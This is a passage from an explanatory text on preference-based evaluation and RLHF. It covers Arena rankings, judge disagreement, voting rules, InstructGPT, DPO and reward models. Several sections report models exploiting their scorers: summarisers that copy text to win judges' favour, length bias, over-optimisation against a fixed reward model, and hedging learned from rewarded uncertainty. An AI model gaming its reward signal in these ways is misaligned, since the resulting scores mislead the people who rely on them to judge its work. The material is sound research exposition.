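They suggest that MT-Bench was sturdier because it had expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also included only six models, which makes a clear gap between first and second more likely.

### What a score leaves out

Even a precise score doesn't show whether a system is good. If every system became worse in a way that left judges' choices unchanged, all the scores would stay the same. When both answers to a medical question are dangerous and a judge picks the less dangerous one, the system that wrote it gets a full win. Chatbot Arena let visitors say that both answers were bad, but a formula that uses only wins, losses and ties can't lower both scores at once. To find out whether the best system is good enough to use, someone has to compare it with a known standard or check its answers directly.

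Scores also depend on the prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general ranking by 7 points, but on the same day it led by only 1 point on prompts about software and IT services (Arena, 2026). Only score differences within a ranking are meaningful, so its scores of 1549 on those prompts and 1527 in the general ranking don't show that it was better at software than at other tasks. For longer conversations, the leading model scored 1564, but with only 605 votes the interval was ± 25.

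A system's score also depends on which opponents it faces. Suppose judges now compare A with C directly in the earlier example. The model predicted that A would win 69 of 100 comparisons, but A wins only 50. No set of scores can match all three results. The best compromise gives A a 53% chance against B, B a 53% chance against C, and A a 57% chance against C. A's lead over B falls from 70 points to 23, even though the votes between A and B haven't changed. The mismatch could be due to chance, a particular strength of C's, or judges who want different things.

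## When judges disagree

In the last example, A beat B 60–40 and B beat C 60–40, but A and C tied, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match. More votes will shrink this mismatch if it comes from judges' mistakes, but will confirm it if the judges want different things.

### Asking the same judge again

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the Reddit summaries, each with 22 votes. Judges split 11–11 on one pair. In both summaries, the poster asked whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US or see new ones, and in one the poster also asked about the best route. On the other pair, all 22 judges preferred a clear sentence about dating a married man to a choppier version that ended "Help me please." If all the judges had been guessing, they would have been unanimous about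 once in two million times.

The 11–11 split is harder to interpret. Perhaps all 22 judges were guessing, or perhaps half of them wanted the question about the route and half found it a distraction. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help. Judges who were guessing would repeat their earlier choice about half the time, no more often than they match a stranger. Judges with firm but opposite preferences would all repeat it. In general, if p is a judge's chance of picking the first summary,

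agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × (variance of p across judges)

This is zero if everyone is guessing, and 50 percentage points if half the judges always choose one summary and half always choose the other. The estimate will be too high if judges remember their earlier answers, and too low if their opinions change between answers.

Repeating pairs also uses up time that judges could spend on new ones. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests looking for contradictions among a judge's existing choices instead. For example, a judge might prefer one sentence to a second and the second to a third for their grammar, then prefer the third to the first because it is more fluent. This check takes less time but misses a lot, since a judge who guesses on all three pairs contradicts themselves only a quarter of the time.

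Neither check works on Arena's published votes. The data don't identify voters, and one person may have voted many times (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more than 1,000 prompts in Arena's data that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner 79% of the time on these prompts, compared with about 73% across all prompts. The researchers think many of these choices were arbitrary. Some voters may have preferred a warmer greeting, but without knowing who voted, nobody can check whether they would choose it again.

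### A cycle without a mistake

Suppose three judges rank three answers, and none of them ever makes a mistake.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, both by two to one. Each judge's own preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

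The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score. At its best fit, it predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had, which here is three out of six votes. If one answer scored higher than the others, the model would predict more than three wins for it. With equal scores, the model predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, although one answer in each pair actually won 67% of the votes. If three million judges voted in the same proportions, the scores would still be equal, and their confidence intervals would be tiny.

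A cycle is the most extreme violation of the model's assumptions. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) distinguishes several degrees of consistency for cases where A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Under weak stochastic transitivity, A wins at least half its comparisons with C. Under strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry scores always satisfy, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The 60–60–50 example meets the weak condition but not the strong one, and a cycle meets neither.

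### Cycles in real comparisons

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined seven sets of human comparisons of AI models, covering text, images, video and search. Four contained a cycle, and all seven failed the strong test. But in every set, one model beat all the others head to head, so the cycles didn't affect first place.

Some of these cycles could easily be due to chance. In one set of image generators, model B beat D with 52% of the votes, D beat C with 52% and C beat B with 51%. By Lee's formula, reliably detecting a 51% win rate takes about 26,000 votes. For three of the seven datasets, the researchers required only one comparison for each pair of models, and a win rate based on a few votes can easily fall on the wrong side of 50%. The cycle they found in early Chatbot Arena data involved three weak models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy.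 *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) had found a cycle among the same three models, but in the same set of about 33,000 conversations, so the two findings aren't independent.

Rankings can also contradict majority preferences when those preferences contain no cycle. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined Chatbot Arena results in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. The Bradley–Terry ranking put all three in that order 77% of the time, and the online Elo ranking did so 68% of the time.

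*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested whether the Bradley–Terry model could explain the votes on 129 AI models and rejected it (p = 0.001). With around 1.5 million votes, however, the test could detect even a slight departure from the model. Simple Elo ratings often predicted win rates better than more complicated systems designed to allow for such departures, across these votes and several games, including chess and tennis. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) likewise describes strong cycles as rare. In its model of the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*, each character in the strongest cycle beat the next at least 59% of the time, compared with 67% in the three-judge example.

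Real judges mostly agree that a garbled answer is worse than a clear one, which makes cycles less likely than they would be if preferences were random. If every mix of rankings of three answers were equally likely, about 6% of mixes would produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows how the risk grows with a longer list by dividing it into separate groups of three. At that rate, a list of 30 answers would have at least a 48% chance of containing a cycle.

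### Mild preferences and serious needs

A vote shows which answer somebody prefers but not how much they care. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most customers, but some of the others may never find out how they could afford college.

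Suppose 80 of 100 students have high incomes and each gains one point if the grant is left out, while the other 20 each gain 20 points if it is included. Including it does far more good, 400 points against 80, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons. If the low-income students gain only two points each, leaving it out is better, 80 points against 40, but the votes are the same. An algorithm given only the votes can't distinguish these two cases, however many votes it collects. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

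They also tested what happens when a dataset mixes two goals. In half of a set of comparisons from Anthropic, judges had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness choices did so 4% of the time but was no better than chance at recognising helpful responses. One trained on both sets scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time.

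The researchers then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, which tends to be wide when judges' choices conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom of this range reduced the 25% to 13% with one version of the method and 20% with another. Both versions were about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model. Ranking this way gives more influence to whoever dislikes a response most. That would help the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

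### The voting rule inside the scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to a mixed group of judges ranks answers the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. For AI outputs, this means ranking each answer by its average win rate against all the others.

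The proof uses the same fact as the three-judge example: at the best fit, an answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals, so the scores must rank the answers by their real average win rates. This assumes that judges compare every pair equally often, that there are enough votes and that each answer can have any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a real reward model is trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and has to generalise to new answers, so its ranking can differ from the Borda order.

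Borda is one of many voting rules, and the choice of rule can decide the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so a third rule, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest of them, A's win over B, which puts B first.

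Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours answers acceptable to most people over those that some love and others hate. A developer may want this for a general-purpose chatbot, but it can also reward bland answers.

Another fault of Borda is that adding a near-copy of an answer can change the winner. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B. We then add B2, a slightly worse copy of B, and every judge ranks it just below B. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against B2, an average of 70%. B takes first place even though no judge has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could happen in training.

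Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the ideal case, this gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. A would then come first again, with two wins to B's one. But a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous vote, so this method discards even more information about disagreement.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet three reasonable conditions: produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and decide between A and B using only people's preferences between those two. Conitzer and colleagues therefore argue that developers should choose a voting rule openly instead of inheriting one from their training method. They suggest having several people rank each set of answers and combining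 their rankings before training. Another option is to predict how each kind of person would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative population.

Their position paper doesn't test whether people would prefer the resulting systems. They also acknowledge that people can manipulate votes. If two judges rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the average is 5, but the third judge can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median would prevent this, since it is 6 either way.

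### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues state directly whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to judge outputs, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers' own preferences also had an influence, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. So did the preferences of the customers who supplied most of the prompts. These customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards the company's own networks. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so the data can't show whether others would have disagreed on those comparisons.

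Even so, this small group's preferences carried over to other judges. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, leaving out a different group each time. The models correctly predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This small gap suggests that the models mostly learned preferences that the contractors shared.

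Most people want a chatbot to follow their instructions and avoid making things up, and this agreement is the best argument for pooling their judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more formal reason. If people's tastes vary in the same way for every answer, pooled comparisons rank the answers in the same order as average benefit would. Pooling goes wrong when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, such as the one about the Pell Grant.

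However, the separate contractors came from the same hiring companies as the first group, so the two groups were probably similar. InstructGPT was also so much better than GPT-3 that judges with quite different tastes could agree on the winner. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree. They also suggest giving more weight to the judgments of minority group members when a text particularly affects them.

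### Representative and personal rankings

To study differences between groups, researchers need to know who the judges are. PRISM is one of the few public datasets that include this information. It contains people's conversations with AI models, their ratings of the responses and details of their backgrounds. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses it to train models on the choices of a more representative panel, selected by sortition, a lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies. This can correct for a shortage of low-income students among the judges, but the other members of a representative panel can still outvote them. The researchers also counted any difference between two ratings, however small, as a win, which discards information about how strong each preference was.

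Different groups of judges may also give different reasons, though the comparison is difficult. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) searched for keywords in PRISM's survey answers and in the reasons that judges gave for their choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Tone came up in 25.5% of the PRISM answers and 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, and fairness in 11.5% and 0.7%. But PRISM participants were describing what they wanted from AI in general, while HelpSteer2 judges were explaining choices between particular responses, and someone who cares a great deal about fairness may have no reason to mention it when comparing two recipes.

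Jung and colleagues let users make their own rankings from Arena's votes. They sorted 135,634 votes from 2025 by topic and found that the models ranked differently from topic to topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. With their tool, a novelist could give more weight to votes on fiction and less to votes on code. Ten people who tried it found it useful for looking beyond the overall ranking. But the tool doesn't change how much each voter counts within a topic. If the novelist likes spare prose and most people who voted on fiction prefer something more ornate, the new ranking will still reflect the majority's taste.

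Judges can also choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared preferences in several countries using responses that expressed different values. The default answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 overwhelmingly favoured self-expression over traditional values or security. Including these answers made people in each country appear to favour self-expression more, because there were more such answers to pick. The researchers propose generating responses that deliberately differ, so that a judge with traditional values can choose an answer that reflects them.

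## From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, at first with colleagues at DeepMind, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train simulated robots, then summarisers, then a general-purpose assistant. The projects differed mainly in what people compared.

### Learning a reward from clips

Reinforcement learning needs constant feedback, and a robot may have to practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. Nobody could watch all of that. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour and trained a reward model to fill in the rest. Three processes ran at the same time:

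1. The system acted in the simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. Software took pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the system's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare.
3. Training adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives a number for each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

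P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a ranking, each competitor's score comes only from its results. Here a neural network calculates the score from what happens in the clip, so it can also score clips that nobody has judged.

The researchers fitted the network by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −μ · ln P − (1 − μ) · ln(1 − P)

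where μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called it a tie. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1, so P is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Minimising the sum of these losses is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is how rankings find their scores.

People occasionally pick the wrong clip even when the better one is obvious. The basic formula gives these mistakes almost no probability, so they could distort the reward model. The researchers assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted chance of choosing either clip between 5% and 95%. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs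 this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

To see how much the system could learn from comparisons alone, the researchers used tasks with known scoring formulas and hid the formulas from the system. They also changed the standard simulations so that an episode no longer ended when the robot fell over, because a system could learn from those endings to stay upright without any feedback from people.

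On eight robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task gave results close to those from training on the formula. On most tasks, a human choice was between half as useful and just as useful as an error-free choice by a program that knew the formula. With 1,400 of the program's choices, the system did slightly better than with the formula, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward. The human results are less certain because they come from one training run per task, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two tasks.

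Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 of the program's choices were enough to match or nearly match training on the game's own score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the system improved a lot but never reached that level. Human choices generally worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, but they worked better in Enduro. A system that is just starting to learn rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the game's score gives it little to learn from, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

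The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a system that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned from clips of early play and captured only part of the goal, and people made no new comparisons to correct it as the system's behaviour changed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep comparing outputs while the system learns.

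This was already affordable. The computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons convey information slowly. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. Comparisons also can't reward something the system has never done. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that requires a long series of correct moves before the player scores, a system trained only on comparisons made no progress.

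The researchers therefore had the system imitate an expert player first, then improve through comparisons. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level, although a program made the comparisons in most of the experiments. Across nine games, the combination usually beat imitation alone, and it outperformed the human expert in two. In Enduro, however, the demonstrations made the results worse because the expert wasn't very good. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation made performance much worse unless the researchers also used the demonstrations to train the reward model.

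### Judges who rewarded copying

A pretrained language model is an easier starting point than a robot that moves at random, because it can already write. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue excerpts from books. Judges saw four continuations and picked the happiest or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. The reward model gives each continuation a score, and the predicted chance that a judge picks it is its exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) for all four. With two options, this reduces to the formula for pairs.

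These tasks needed little data. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model was preferred to the original in 88% of comparisons for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. The researchers also trained a second model to score highly with a classifier that recognises positive product reviews. Judges preferred the model trained on people's choices to this one in 77% of comparisons, so the classifier was a poor substitute for asking people about stories.

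Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes in each update. Many small updates can still take a model a long way, so the researchers also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y in response to prompt x. The probability of that output is π(y|x) under the model in training and π₀(y|x) under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an output 100 times more probable and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. The researchers scaled the reward model so that scores for the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. The output therefore has to score almost half a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty.

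The penalty helps keep the text fluent. It also keeps outputs similar to those that judges have seen, where the reward model is more reliable. In a test with an automatic measure of happiness, a model trained without the penalty continued a passage about a woman in love with words such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

In a more alarming example, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what judges liked least. Reversing the reward would normally have led to gibberish, but the same error also reversed the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The instructions had told judges to reject sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving judges a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota's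 workers can pull to stop a production line.

Summarising was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices each for Reddit posts and news articles, again with four options at a time. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| A model trained to imitate references | 97% | 80% |
| The first three sentences of the original | 45% | 40% |

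The last row suggests that the apparent success in the first row came from judges' liking for copied text. The trained models, which the researchers called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, although they often skipped greetings and other unimportant openings.

Copying helped keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind. Among those from models trained on human comparisons, 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 from models trained by imitation. The instructions told judges to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. Judges may therefore have been following their instructions correctly when they preferred a copied sentence to an inaccurate paraphrase.

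But that doesn't explain why they preferred copied sentences so strongly to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges were mainly checking whether the text was copied, which is much quicker than checking that a summary is accurate and complete. Later results from Stiennon and colleagues support this for Reddit posts, where their more closely supervised judges rated simple copying poorly. For news, the preference is easier to explain because the reference summaries were often poor.

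The continuous feedback that had helped in Pong made the problem harder to catch. New choices went into training so quickly that the reward model could learn from a careless judge before anybody identified that judge. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that it is "perilous" to test a model with the same group of people who trained it. A high win rate then shows that the model learned what those people reward, which may not be what the researchers wanted.

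### Summaries with closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches. After each batch, they retrained the reward model and the summariser on everything collected so far, then sent the judges new summaries. Judges could still respond to the system's latest behaviour, and the researchers had time to check their work between rounds. The researchers also used pairs of summaries instead of sets of four, and trained and monitored the judges much more closely.

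Their models first learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, and were then trained with PPO and the same kind of drift penalty. The smaller of the two main models won 61% of its comparisons with the Reddit summaries, while a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate won 43%. Ziegler's team had used a smaller model and less careful supervision, so the improvement between the two projects can't be credited to the judges alone.

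Part of the gain came from length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries, which can include more of the post. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates against the references by about 5 percentage points, to around 65% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters. It also removed about a third of that model's lead over an imitation model of the same size. The reward model may have contributed to the extra length. When people edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

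In other ways, the reward model was quite sensitive to small changes in wording that altered the meaning. The researchers swapped the roles of people in reference summaries, so that "he left her" might become "she left him." The largest reward model they tested this way scored the original higher 97% of the time.

Judges also gave summaries separate scores out of 7. The larger trained model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the imitation model. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

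The training also improved the models' summaries of news articles, even though it hadn't included any. The larger model's summaries were about half as long as those from a model of the same size trained on news summaries, but judges rated them almost as highly. This is some evidence that the reward model had learned general features of a good summary and not just the habits of Reddit users.

This result doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have people write an equivalent set of high-quality summaries, so the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, which judges often thought was mediocre. The project also took thousands of hours of judges' work, and training the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

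### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, and it often continued a request instead of answering it. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it responded with more story requests. Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to make it follow instructions of every kind:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
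2. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first step practised on about 31,000 further prompts, using PPO to earn high scores from the reward model.

The first two datasets included prompts that contractors made up, because few customers were writing instructions to GPT-3 yet. The third needed no human answers or rankings, since the reward model scored the outputs.

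For a prompt x with K ranked answers, the reward model's loss is

loss = −(1 / C(K, 2)) · Σ ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The sum covers all C(K, 2) pairs that K answers form. In each pair, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other one. As in the robot experiments, the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference between their scores into a predicted chance that y_w is preferred. Dividing the sum by C(K, 2) keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four.

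In the third step, training maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ · average of ln π(z)

The first average is over prompts x and the model's own answers y. It contains the reward and the drift penalty, where π₀ is now the model trained on contractors' answers. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets their weight.

The researchers added this last part because training on people's preferences had made the model worse at other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Training on the original text reduced this loss more than a stronger drift penalty did. The resulting model still scored below GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

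Judges strongly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table shows how often they preferred the largest version.

| Opponent, also with 175 billion parameters | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
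| GPT-3 trained only on contractors' answers | 73% |

The last row is the best indication of what the comparisons added, because both models had learned from the same written answers. The second row shows that a good prompt could close some of the gap without any training. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt.

Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Comparisons could therefore make an existing model more useful with little extra computing, at least for these customers. Some of the improvement extended beyond the training data. More than 96% of the data was in English, but InstructGPT could write the French story about the frog. It still sometimes answered French prompts in English.

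### What the 85% measures

InstructGPT was trained on people's preferences and tested mainly by them. If contractors had overvalued confident language, for instance, both the training and the test would have rewarded it. Judges who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT, but they could have overvalued confident language too.

Ouyang and colleagues also reported measures that didn't ask which answer people preferred.

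| Measure | Who or what scored it | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts when the answer should use only a supplied text | Contractors | 21% of answers, against 41% |
| TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true | People | True and informative about twice as often |
| Toxic language after a request to be respectful | Software | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| Toxic language without that request | Software | No clear difference |
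| Two tests for social bias | Probabilities of paired sentences | No improvement |

The first result is the most relevant to everyday use, but it isn't fully independent. The contractors were now judging whether an answer contained made-up information, but they could have missed the same errors in both tasks. The TruthfulQA result didn't hold for every model size, since the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The automatic toxicity test is more independent, but its results were less impressive. When the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions.

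InstructGPT was much better at doing what people asked and invented fewer facts, but it wasn't better in every important way, so the 85% isn't a measure of overall improvement.

Some of InstructGPT's faults may have come from the instructions to judges. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed factors such as the ball's density. The researchers had told judges to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging even when the answer was obvious. InstructGPT also offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers thought the training data included too few questions with false premises.

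### Training without a separate reward model

PPO is difficult to run because a typical set-up uses several large networks and has to keep generating new answers during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train a language model directly on comparisons. Their method, DPO, has the same goal as the usual one, a high reward with limited drift, but it doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

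Their derivation starts with a known result. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against drift is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each answer's original probability increases or decreases according to its reward, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. If β is 1, the best model gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If β is 0.1, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is much weaker, and the first answer gets over 99.99%.

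In practice, nobody can calculate Z(x), because it requires adding up every possible answer. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. In the example with β = 1, the difference is ln(73/50) − ln(27/50), or about 1, which matches the original difference in reward. The probabilities therefore contain all the reward information needed for a comparison.

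The loss for a comparison is therefore

loss = −ln σ(β · ln(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β · ln(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)))

This is the reward model's loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce incoherent text.

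DPO did at least as well as PPO in these tests, but its lead was modest. With GPT-4 judging Reddit summaries, DPO's output beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 responses. In the same direct comparison, GPT-4 favoured DPO 54% of the time when the prompt mentioned conciseness but only 47% when it didn't. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so these experiments couldn't show whether DPO would work as well for the largest language models.

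In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers that another model wrote. Christiano and colleagues had found that relying on a fixed set was risky in Pong. A language model that stays close to a competent starting point is less likely to go wrong, but Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in performance late in one training run and asked whether it was a sign of over-optimisation.

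### Human comparisons in current training

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers now repeatedly update the comparisons, reward models and test prompts instead of running InstructGPT's three steps once. They can also use choices made by AI models. Researchers are still trying to get more from each human judgment. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how to choose the pairs, a question Christiano's team had tried to answer by looking for disagreement among its reward models.

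Leading laboratories still pay people to compare outputs. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that workers from outside platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic also says its later training aims for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. People's choices are therefore one influence among several, and it is unclear from this description how large that influence is or whether the choices train the models directly.

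Other developers use the method without collecting any new human judgments. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after its initial training, "RLHF" means reinforcement learning against an existing public reward model. The recipe takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, but doesn't train on the choices people made. Human preferences can enter this stage only through the data used to build the reward model. Training on the full set of prompts also made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding, which is a version of InstructGPT's alignment tax.

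Researchers can also use human comparisons to check a model after training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a system trained on written specifications of what a good answer to each prompt should contain. People compared its answers with the original model's without knowing which was which. A majority of judges preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The judges weren't experts and the test was small, so the researchers treat it as a check on their automatic results, not a definitive evaluation.

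## Automated judges and written rubrics

People can't read every answer a model writes during training, so developers use software to score most of them. The software is usually a reward model, but it can also be a general-purpose language model given instructions or a rubric. These scorers imitate human judgment more closely than ROUGE does. But a scorer that doesn't change during training is still a fixed metric, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes.

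### A small error and heavy training

When people made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). These averages don't show the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. Training a system to score well on the reward model can make this bias visible, because the system can raise its score slightly by lengthening any summary.

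More data reduces such errors only slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

The researchers tested how far they could optimise for a reward model's score by training a series of summarisers against an early version of the model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. Judges then compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but after heavy training the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. This problem, called over-optimisation, also occurs with ROUGE.

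### The shape of the curve

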